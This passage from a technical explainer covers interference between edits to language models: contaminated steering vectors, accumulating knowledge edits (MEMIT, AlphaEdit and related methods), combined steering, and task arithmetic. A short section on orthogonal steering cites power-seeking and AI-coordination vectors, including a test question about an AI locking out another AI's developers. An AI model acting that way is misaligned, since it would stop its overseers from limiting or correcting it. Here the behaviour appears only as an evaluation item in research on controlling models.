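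With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so 72% of its squared length lay along that topic. The benchmark score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. This score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the instruction. The topic adds unwanted content, and it also makes the concept's component of the vector smaller, because the method rescales every vector to the same length before applying it.

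Deleting the topic direction from the contaminated vector raised the score to 0.583, slightly higher than with balanced examples. This is good evidence that the problem was in the vector rather than the model, since a direction for the concept without the topic was already available.

That repair requires knowing the topic, but Xenos and colleagues also propose a filter that doesn't. It keeps only the parts of the vector that lie along directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. With the skewed examples, the filter reduced the vector's cosine with the topic to 0.071, and the score was 0.543, 12% below the filter's score with balanced examples. On ordinary data, it raised the scores of difference-of-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. Contamination may therefore be common even when nobody introduces it deliberately, although the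 filter could also have raised the scores for other reasons.

It could also explain some side effects that look like overlap inside the model. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, a single pattern, in which edits made answers more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. The models may link many behaviours to elaboration. Or prompts written to bring out initiative or careful explanation may also call for fuller answers, in which case many of the vectors would contain elaboration from the start. Answer length alone, however, explained at most 19% of the side effects.

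Rebuilding the vector from examples with a different mix of topics, lengths and formats would help distinguish contamination from overlap in the model. A side effect caused by contamination should change with the examples, while one caused by overlap should persist. Subtracting a contaminated vector from an unedited activation to get the opposite effect pushes the text away from sport as well as from casual tone.

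Better examples can't remove overlap in the model itself, and removing one overlap may increase another. When three features are arranged at 120 degrees in a plane, adding d₁ changes each of the other two readouts by −0.5 before the cutoff. Subtracting the component of d₁ along d₂ leaves a vector that doesn't affect the second readout but changes the third by −0.75. No nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, so any edit in the plane must change at least one of those readouts.

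## How do repeated knowledge edits interfere with one another?

Like steering directions, the keys of stored facts can overlap, so editing one fact also shifts the values of others. A single shift is usually too small to affect an answer, but the shifts add up over the thousands of edits that someone maintaining a model may want to make.

### The formula for one edit

ROME, MEMIT and their successors edit the second weight matrix W of an MLP, which returns the value Wk for a key k. Let K be a matrix with one column for each key the layer has learned, and let V hold the matching values. These methods assume that training has brought WK as close to V as possible in squared error. To insert a new value v for the key k, the editor looks for the matrix W' that minimises |W'K − V|² among all those that satisfy W'k = v. As Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Knowledge in Superposition*, the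 solution is

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean). It measures how strongly the keys vary along each direction and which entries vary together. Nobody can list every key a model has learned, so editors estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text. The vector L points from the old value, Wk, to the new one.

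The derivation starts with the original matrix W, for which setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives WC = VKᵀ. The requirement that W'k = v adds one term, so W'C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Lkᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the formula. Multiplying the new matrix by k then gives W'k = Wk + L(kᵀC⁻¹k), which equals v only for the L above.

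This is the edit W + u wᵀ from earlier, with u = L and w = C⁻¹k. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along directions that many keys share, so the edit changes the output less on ordinary inputs. A separate gradient descent search finds the new value v, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT replaces the requirement W'k = v with a penalty on the error, which lets it fit many facts in one update.

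### How an edit shifts other facts

Now put the key of another fact, kⱼ, into a matrix in which someone has edited fact i. Its value has moved by p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where δᵢ is the change the editor made to the value of fact i, and

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

With p = 0 the other fact is safe, and with p = 1 its value moves by as much as the edited one.

The coefficient p measures how much the two keys overlap after whitening, which multiplies every key by C^(−1/2) so that the keys vary equally in all directions. It equals the inner product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key.

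For example, suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whitening then halves the first entry of each key, so A = (2, 0) becomes (1, 0) and B = (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). Their inner product is 1, and their squared lengths are 1 for A and 2 for B. An edit to A therefore moves B's value by the full amount, while an edit to B moves A's value by only half. The coefficient is asymmetric because the inner product is divided by the squared length of whichever key is edited.

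Hu and colleagues extend the formula to n edits by adding up the updates:

Wₙ = W₀ + L₁(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ + ... + Lₙ(C⁻¹kₙ)ᵀ

The value of an original fact j moves by the sum of p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ over all n edits. For a fact that the editor changed at step j, the sum starts at step j + 1, because edit j sets the value exactly, regardless of earlier edits. Earlier edits are therefore disturbed more than later ones. In a sequence of 1,000 edits, the first is shifted by 999 later edits and the last by none.

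### Measured overlap

Hu and colleagues chose 128 facts that all eleven of their models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, complete correctly. They computed p for every ordered pair of facts, which gives a 128 × 128 matrix for each layer. They found overlap between different facts at every layer of every model. Most values of p are close to zero and average about zero, but a few are large.

Larger models appear to have less overlap. In the first layer, the matrices become visibly emptier from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J. To compare more models, Hu and colleagues use kurtosis, which is high when most values sit near the mean and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis tends to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. But halving every overlap would leave it unchanged, so it only indirectly measures how much edits interfere.

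The best-known example is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. Hu and colleagues report a first-layer overlap between them above 0.95 in four models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. Their tables show slightly more variation. In the smallest GPT-2, an edit to Mayakovsky moves Bukovsky's value by 0.98 times the size of the edit, but the figure is 0.87 in the other direction. Hu and colleagues predict that if someone edits this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model will also give French as Bukovsky's.

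They attribute the high overlaps to the close relation between the facts, but spelling is a more likely cause. They take each key at the last token of the subject's name, and all seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J end in the same letters or digits, such as Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. GPT-J's first MLP runs alongside attention instead of after it, so its input contains no information about earlier tokens, and two names that end in the same token have the same key. The next-highest overlap in GPT-J is only 0.13. Editors usually change later layers, such as 4 to 8 in Llama 3, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name.

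High overlap is harder to avoid when several edits concern the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested sequences of 5 to 40 such edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score of the paper's own method fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Does the damage grow in proportion to the number of edits?

Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly and tends to infinity. That would be right if each edit pushed a fact's value in the same direction as the one before, but the overlaps average zero, which suggests that much of the interference cancels out.

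Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.02 and every edit has a length of 1. If all the shifts point the same way, 10,000 edits move a fact's value by 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If their signs are random and independent, the expected square of the total shift is the sum of the squared individual shifts, 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4, so the typical total shift is 2. This typical shift grows with the square root of the number of edits.

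With random signs, the accumulated shift reaches the length of one deliberate edit after about 2,500 edits, compared with 50 if all shifts are aligned. After 10,000 edits, the shift is 2, twice the length of a deliberate edit, so random signs delay the damage but don't make that many edits safe.

Even slight alignment between the shifts makes growth linear again. If 5% of each shift points in a common direction, that part grows by 0.001 per edit and reaches 10 after 10,000 edits, five times as much as the random part. There is some evidence that edits aren't independent. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between consecutive weight updates in GPT-J and found it far from zero for plain fine-tuning.

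Hu and colleagues tested their prediction by editing GPT-J with ROME until it lost unrelated facts. The model's confidence in those facts fell as the edits accumulated, but random shifts would also have lowered it.

### Growing weights and sudden collapse

The calculation so far assumes that all edits have the same size. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that edits get larger as they accumulate. For the simple case in which C is the identity matrix, they prove that

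|Wₙ|² = |Wₙ₋₁|² + (|new value|² − |old value|²) / |key|²

where |W| is the norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. They also found that the search for a new value returns longer vectors when the matrix is already large. Each edit enlarges the matrix, which lengthens the next value, which enlarges the matrix further. If the squared norm grows by 1% per edit, for instance, it is 53 times as large after 400 edits.

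With MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm rose along a nearly straight line in Llama 3 and GPT-J, as expected if the norm grows exponentially. When edits were made one at a time, Llama 3 collapsed, by Liu and colleagues' definition, after about 400 edits with MEMIT and about 4,000 with AlphaEdit.

The growth doesn't stay exponential over longer sequences of edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT in batches of 100. The norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 5,590 over the first 2,000 edits, a factor of 53, and then to 20,947 over the next 8,000, a factor of less than 4. Batching may account for some of the difference. The square-root estimate doesn't apply here because the edits were far from unit-sized.

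A large matrix is harmful because its layer adds longer vectors to the residual stream, which outweigh what the other layers add. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama 3 in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Before editing, the MLP at layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the combined length of all the vectors that layers add to the stream. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers edited with MEMIT accounted for 85% in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the editing methods succeed partly because of this growth, since a layer that adds longer vectors can override what other layers contribute.

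The collapse can be sudden. When Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT in 20 rounds, editing success and general language skills were stable at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and were almost gone by round 20. Over the same period, the matrix's dominant singular directions (the directions in which it has the strongest effect) rotated to nearly right angles from the originals. Much of the model's performance depended on these directions. Keeping only the largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of singular values, preserved about 63% of the model's original performance on language tests.

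Collapse can be sudden even if interference grows only linearly, because a model gives the same answer until some other token overtakes the correct one. If the correct answer leads by 3 logits and each edit removes 0.002, the answer stays the same for 1,500 edits and then changes. Many facts with similar leads would fail at about the same time.

### Editing in unused directions

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in the paper of that name, tries to make the overlap with existing knowledge zero. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and looks for directions that none of them use, known as the null space. A matrix P projects each update Δ onto those directions. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edited matrix returns the old value for every key in the sample:

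(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose the protected keys use only the first two of three entries, and the new fact has the key k = (3, 4, 0.5). To have zero overlap with every protected key, the edit can respond only to the third entry, so w must be (0, 0, 2) to make w·k = 1. But the output for a key outside the protected sample, such as (1, 1, 0.1), still changes by a fifth as much as the output for the new fact's key.

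The guarantee is also only approximate for the facts in the sample. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. Earlier edits have weaker protection. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, the method minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔP|² + |ΔPKₚ|²

The last term penalizes changes to earlier edits but doesn't prevent them. As Kₚ fills the unused directions, new and old edits increasingly interfere with each other in the same space.

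On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for 99% of facts after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 66% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's edits also disturbed existing knowledge. The score on neighbouring facts, which concern other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer, fell from 89% to 68%. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a neighbouring question might ask where the Louvre is.

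Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores in their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of edited facts for which the new answer was more likely.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48% | 98% |

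A model that outputs noise scores about 50%, because the test compares only two answers. The figures for 5,000 edits are suspicious because it is hard to see how GPT-J could lose thousands of edits and then recover nearly all of them while the editing continued. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an evaluation artefact. Gupta and colleagues found a similar success rate in Llama 3 after 10,000 edits (73%) but a much higher one in GPT2-XL (89%).

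Repeated edits also damaged general skills. Llama 3's score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000. After only 2,000 edits, the models' free-form text was often incoherent. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code improved the output of the unedited models but not that of the edited ones.

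AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B (99.8%) but not on Gemma-2-2B (45%). Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the method's assumption that a change to the weights passes straight into the stream. The method also seemed to fail on Phi-3, but the test was probably not working, because the unedited model already preferred the false answer 46% of the time.

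### Limiting the size of edits

Several newer methods limit weight growth directly. ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. It also stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most likely token in every context the search uses. Without this early stop, Llama 3 gave facts edited with MEMIT an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training.

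Liu and colleagues argue that limiting each step is not enough, because many small steps can still make the values longer and longer. Their method, norm-anchor scaling (NAS), keeps the direction of each new value but rescales it to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. This takes one extra line of code. In Llama 3, it delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits without NAS, lasted to the end of the test at about 21,000. Since MEMIT still collapsed, growing values can't be the only cause.

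REVIVE, from Zhang and colleagues, removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the dominant singular directions of the original matrix. It doesn't explicitly limit the matrix's size, yet the norm of the GPT-J matrix rose only from 106 to 163 over 10,000 edits. Protecting these directions and preventing growth therefore largely happen together, so it's hard to tell which keeps the model working.

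The next table compares these methods on CounterFact in Llama 3. The paraphrase column shows how often the new answer was also more probable than the old one when the question was reworded.

| Method | Edits | Edits per update | New answer | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | – | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| MEMIT, in the ENCORE tests | 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 49% | 51% |
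| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | 89% | 78% | 60% |
| MEMIT, in the REVIVE tests | 10,000 | 100 | 62% | 55% | 48% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 100 | 96% | 85% | 62% |
| AlphaEdit, in the NAS tests | 20,877 | 1 | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| NAS | 20,877 | 1 | 98% | 83% | 60% |

All three remedies keep the new facts in place, but none protects the neighbouring facts well. Models edited with them score 60% to 62% on those neighbouring facts, much closer to the 50% of a ruined model than to the 90% of an unedited one. Gupta and colleagues say that ENCORE causes no noticeable loss of performance, but they are referring to six standard language tests, not to neighbouring facts.

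The number of facts per update also matters. Ma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit 100 facts at a time in Llama 3, and after about 20,000 edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the model gave the new answer 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and got only 22% after about the same number of edits. Both used eight-billion-parameter versions of the model. A batch update takes the overlaps within the batch into account, and batching needs 200 changes to the weights instead of about 19,000. Results also depend on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit reached 97% on the same questions while editing one fact at a time.

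### Learning from earlier edits

Ma and colleagues study a group of editors that keep working through much longer sequences of edits. For each fact, these editors compute a gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change. They then subtract the running average of the gradients and divide by their running spread. Subtracting the average removes the component that all edits share, which would otherwise add up linearly. Under several assumptions, including that the gradients change more and more slowly, Ma and colleagues prove that the updates stay bounded in size and that updates for unrelated facts approach right angles to one another on average.

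Earlier edits can then help later ones. The editors did better on the second half of a sequence when they had also processed the first half, which Ma and colleagues attribute to better estimates of the average and spread. Their method, StableEdit, therefore begins with a few warm-up edits. It also fully whitens the gradients instead of rescaling each entry separately. After 500,000 edits with real facts from Wikidata, Llama 3 gave the new answer 72% of the time and answered paraphrases correctly 67% of the time, up from 25% and 35% before editing.

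They call normalisation the core of this stability because removing it caused a "dramatic collapse" in Mistral-7B. But the scores without it were almost exactly those of the unedited model (39.13% and 39.14% for new answers, for example), so the edits had no effect. This shows that normalisation makes the updates large enough to work. The angles between updates are better evidence that normalisation reduces interference, because their cosine stayed near zero with it and moved away from zero without it.

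### Which side effects are harmful?

An edit to one fact should sometimes change others. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also change its answer about which country the tower is in. The formula for p does not distinguish these desirable changes from damage. The pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in Hu and colleagues include two wordings of a single fact, that the University of Washington is based in Seattle and that it is located in Seattle. Complete overlap is desirable here because a new location should appear in both sentences.

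Logically related edits don't necessarily have overlapping keys, though. Li and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on pairs of edits in which the second should overrule a consequence of the first. For example, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then no longer treat Jacques as Marie's husband. With ROME and MEMIT, the second edit changed the probability of the outdated fact by less than 2%. When both edits were about the same subject and relation, ROME's second edit lowered that probability by 94% or more. These methods attach a fact to its subject's key, so an edit that uses Jacques's key has little effect on a fact attached to Marie's.

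In another test, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The model should then give German as the language of *Hamlet*, because the play is one of Shakespeare's notable works. Neither edit gives any reason to doubt that Shakespeare wrote it, yet ROME lowered the probability of that fact by 70% in GPT2-XL and 81% in GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT also often failed to change the language of *Hamlet* to German. Newer models may connect facts better.

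Eliminating all overlap, which Hu and colleagues call lossless editing, would protect the link between Shakespeare and *Hamlet* but wouldn't update facts that follow from the edits. A model could still get some of these right without overlap. For example, a model asked which river flows through the city with the Eiffel Tower could retrieve the edited location, Rome, and then the unedited fact that the Tiber flows through Rome. But if it has stored the answer "Seine" separately under the tower's name, someone has to edit that answer too. Li and colleagues suggest using logical rules from a knowledge graph to find such linked facts.

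The usual test scores alone can't distinguish the two kinds of change. On the fact-checking set FEVER, 20,000 edits with StableEdit raised Llama 3's score on supposedly unrelated facts from 0.3% to 69%. The model probably stored many of these facts already and learned from the edits what form the answers should take. A model that has learned 10,000 false statements from CounterFact should do somewhat worse on a test of general knowledge, because some correct answers now contradict the edits. But those contradictions don't explain why a model would also lose the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

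## What happens when several behaviours are edited at once?

A user who wants concise, expert answers can add a steering vector for each trait, but the two vectors may partly cancel. Other pairs of vectors may reinforce each other and push the model further than intended. Both problems can also occur when someone adds together several changes to a model's weights.

### Adding steering vectors

With two vectors, the edit is

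h' = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

If v₁ and v₂ have length one and cosine c, adding them at strengths a₁ and a₂ moves the activation by a₁ + c a₂ along v₁ and by a₂ + c a₁ along v₂. When both strengths are 1, the activation moves by 1 + c along each vector.

Ghasemi and colleagues measured the cosines between vectors for five tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for concise and expert answers had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both at unit length moves the activation by 0.55 along each, compared with 1 for either vector alone. The vectors for casual and empathetic answers had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both moves the activation by 1.46 along each. Opposed directions are a problem only for someone who wants more of both behaviours. Adding the concise vector and subtracting the expert one moves the activation by 1.45 in the intended direction along each.

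Difference-of-means vectors also vary in length. Among five personality traits in the same model, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest in an early layer (layer 7). The ratio was 1.4 halfway through the network and 1.6 later, at layer 21. Different traits had the longest vector at different depths. Suppose two vectors have lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45. Adding both moves the activation by 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35 along the longer one and by 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 along the shorter one. This would probably weaken the behaviour that the shorter vector was added to strengthen.

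Rescaling the vectors to the same length solves this but leaves the overlap. If the aim is to move the activation by t₁ along v₁ and by t₂ along v₂, the first strength has to be

a₁ = (t₁ − c t₂) / (1 − c²)

and the second follows by swapping the subscripts. Moving by 1 along both the concise and expert vectors takes a strength of 1.82 for each. At a cosine of −0.9 it would take 10, and the total edit would be 4.5 units long, so the text might well fall apart before both behaviours appeared.

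### Making the vectors orthogonal

Another remedy is to remove v₁'s component along v₂, replacing v₁ with v₁ − c v₂. Adding the new vector doesn't move the activation along v₂, but the new vector has only 1 − c² of the original squared length. For casual and empathetic answers, that is 79%. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* reports a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs in a Llama 2 model, which would leave only 24%.

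Removing the overlap does no harm if it comes from an accident of the examples, such as both sets having short prompts. But two behaviours may also overlap because they share content. One question in the coordination set asks whether the model would lock out another AI's developers, who plan to limit that AI because it is too powerful. Answering yes shows coordination, but it also helps an AI keep its power. Removing the power direction from the coordination vector may leave a vector for cooperating on harmless matters, which isn't the behaviour the questions test.

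The paper's own method changes the coordinates instead. It writes the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the two vectors as z₁v₁ + z₂v₂, and sets z₁ and z₂ to the desired values. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 2) equals 1.5v₁ + 2.5v₂. Setting z₁ to 4 moves the activation to (5.5, 2) and leaves z₂ at 2.5, so the two edits don't overwrite each other, in whichever order they are made.

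The two coordinates are independent, but the two directions still overlap. In the example, changing only z₁ raises the activation's score along v₂ (its inner product with v₂) from 3.4 to 4.9. Adding 2.5 to z₁ is the same as adding 2.5v₁ to the activation, so the new coordinates make no difference to ordinary steering. They matter only when the edit sets a behaviour to a fixed value.

The next table shows results for ten combinations of related behaviours in Llama 2, with an average cosine of 0.76. The range is how far the difference between two answers' logits moves as one behaviour's setting goes from −1 to 1 while the other's stays fixed. Sensitivity is how much that difference varies on average when only the other behaviour's setting changes, so lower is better.

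| Method | Range, other behaviour at −1 | Range, other behaviour at 1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| Setting one score, then the other | 3.22 | 3.04 | 0.98 or 0.36, depending on the order |
| Setting both in the new coordinates | 3.22 | 3.51 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement in range comes from setting values instead of adding vectors. The new coordinates add nothing further in one column and 0.47 in the other. The lower sensitivity may partly reflect smaller edits, because under the paper's basic formulas, going from −1 to 1 moves an activation by twice the distance between the two class means when the edit adds a vector, but by just that distance when it sets a value.

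The method's advantage is less clear in other tests. When a language model scored free text from 0 to 10, the new coordinates gave ranges of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for addition. In Qwen3-8B, they did better than addition when the other behaviour was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but worse when it was at 1 (0.38 against 0.62).

Adding steering vectors together can give worse results than not steering. The same researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers. Adding the vectors at full length lowered the share of truthful answers from 63% to 43.5%, and the other two scores also fell. Setting the values instead raised the share of truthful answers to 84%, or to 78.5% in the orthogonalised coordinates. In this experiment, orthogonalising slightly lowered all three scores.

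### Warmth without flattery

The paper's main example is a model for therapy, which should be warm towards patients without telling them whatever they want to hear. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Edit | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth added | 84.5% | 66.0% |
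| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by orthogonalised addition | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, set in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Orthogonalising recovered about 12 points of warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before steering. The row for orthogonalised addition presumably comes from removing one vector's component along the other, because changing coordinates alone would have given the same result as ordinary addition. The interference was mostly one-way, since subtracting sycophancy more than halved warmth but adding warmth hardly changed sycophancy.

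The researchers had tried to separate warmth from sycophancy by generating answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, with the same facts and the same degree of agreement at every level. Even so, the part of the plane for warm but not sycophantic answers contained hardly any examples. Orthogonalising can move an activation there, but the model may have had little training in turning such an activation into text.

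### Rotating towards a shared target

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, turns each activation towards a direction that combines all the wanted behaviours. It uses a single rotation in one shared subspace, because separate rotations would interfere much as added vectors do. The procedure is:

1. For each behaviour, find two axes: the difference of means, and a direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation between paired examples.
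2. Combine the axes of all the behaviours into one subspace, which has at most four dimensions for two behaviours.
3. Score each token along each difference of means. A behaviour with a positive score gets a weight of zero, and one with a score of −3 gets a weight of 3.
4. Add up the difference-of-means directions, multiplied by these weights, and rescale the sum to length one. This is the target for that token.
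5. Point the part of the activation inside the subspace at the target, keeping its length, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.
6. Optionally, add a small extra push for each behaviour in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the two main directions are perpendicular and a token scores −3 and −4 along them and 0 along the other axes. The target is (0.6, 0.8), so the token moves to (3, 4) and both scores become positive. If the token instead scores −3 and 4, only the first behaviour needs correcting and the target is (1, 0). According to the paper's pseudocode, the token then moves to (5, 0), which reduces its score for the second behaviour from 4 to 0. The overview of the method suggests that ORBIT uses only the first behaviour's axes in such cases, which would give (3, 4).

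Rotation can't remove a conflict between two directions. The best equal compromise is the direction halfway between them, which has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each, where c is the cosine between the original two. This cosine with each direction is 0.85 for casual and empathetic answers but only 0.52 for concise and expert ones.

The table shows the average scores for the target behaviours when the researchers steered two at once. A language model gave the scores, on a scale of 0 to 10. The tones are the same five as before, and the traits are deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

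| Model | Tones: unsteered | Tones: addition | Tones: ORBIT | Traits: unsteered | Traits: addition | Traits: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

ORBIT has a clear advantage over addition on traits and a small one on tones, but with three tones at once, addition scored slightly higher in two of the three models. An average can hide a behaviour that got worse. In the smallest model, the weakest of three tones ended up 0.99 points below its unsteered score on average, with both ORBIT and addition.

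It's hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the shared subspace, because ORBIT edits every layer while the addition baseline edits one. ORBIT also has an optional push, which is a form of addition. On pairs of traits in Qwen, rotation alone reached 2.43 and the push raised this to 3.51, so the push provided more than half of the gain over the unsteered model.

A more direct test compares ORBIT with adding up the changes from separate rotations. For empathy and sycophancy, ORBIT raised the scores from 6.75 and 1.94 to 8.75 and 3.44, while the summed rotations barely changed them, giving 6.88 and 1.88. Both methods had little effect on the opposed pair, conciseness and expertise. ORBIT raised conciseness from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69, compared with 6.06 and 7.63 for the summed rotations.

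Increasing one behaviour while reducing another worked far better. When ORBIT made the same model more casual and less expert, the casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence dropped from 95 to 84 out of 100.

### Vectors that hardly overlap

If the cosine is close to zero, each behaviour receives about 1 and there is little overlap to correct. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, compared vectors for output language and conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models. They made the language vectors from the same kind of text in different languages, and the conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". The cosines between the two were near zero in most layers and slightly positive in late ones.

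They then added each vector at a layer where it worked well alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness. The combination could produce both behaviours at once. When asked in English how vaccines protect people, the model gave a very short answer in German. But the German was ungrammatical, and part of the answer translates as "No infection: No illness, no pain."

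The two edits together generally had a lower average score than a prompt asking for a short answer in the target language. The score combined language, brevity and relevance. Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the slight overlap between the vectors in late layers explains the uneven results. This is doubtful, because a positive cosine should reinforce both behaviours at these strengths, unless they overshoot. The cosine also compares vectors at the same layer, but in the experiment eight layers had already processed the language edit before the conciseness vector was added.

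Even when the chosen vectors have low cosine similarity, steering with them can change other behaviours. For example, steering a trait unrelated to refusal can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

People can also combine edits in the weights. A task vector τ is the change that fine-tuning on one task makes to a model's weights. Adding several task vectors to the original weights θ₀ should give one model that can do all the tasks:

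θ = θ₀ + a(τ₁ + τ₂ + ...)

Subtracting a task vector τ, the change in weights from fine-tuning on a task, gives θ₀ − aτ and should make the model worse at that task. The model with weights θ₀ was never fine-tuned, so the subtraction is an attempt to produce the opposite effect of fine-tuning rather than to undo it.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested both operations on CLIP models, which match images with text. The eight classification tasks included car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For subtraction, they chose the strength so that the model kept about 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

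| Test | Smaller model (ViT-B/32) | Larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, original model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Eight tasks, all task vectors added | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Eight tasks, all added, linearised | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| Target task, its vector subtracted | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Target task, subtracted, linearised | 10.9% | 7.9% |

The combined models reached 77% and 89% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task separately, so adding the vectors caused some interference but kept most of what the separate models had learned.

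The linearised rows replace the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

Here x is an input, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The researchers fine-tuned this approximation directly. In it, the effects of two task vectors on the output add up, and subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect to adding it. This may partly explain why the linearised models forgot more.

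Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that the approximation does not hold for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning, contrary to an earlier explanation that such fine-tuning changes the weights too little to break it. When they put the ordinary task vectors into the approximation, accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 71.4% to 57.1% in the smaller model.

### When task vectors stay out of each other's way

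Their alternative explanation is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks, the condition is

- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁) on inputs from task 1
- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₂τ₂) on inputs from task 2
- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) on all other inputs

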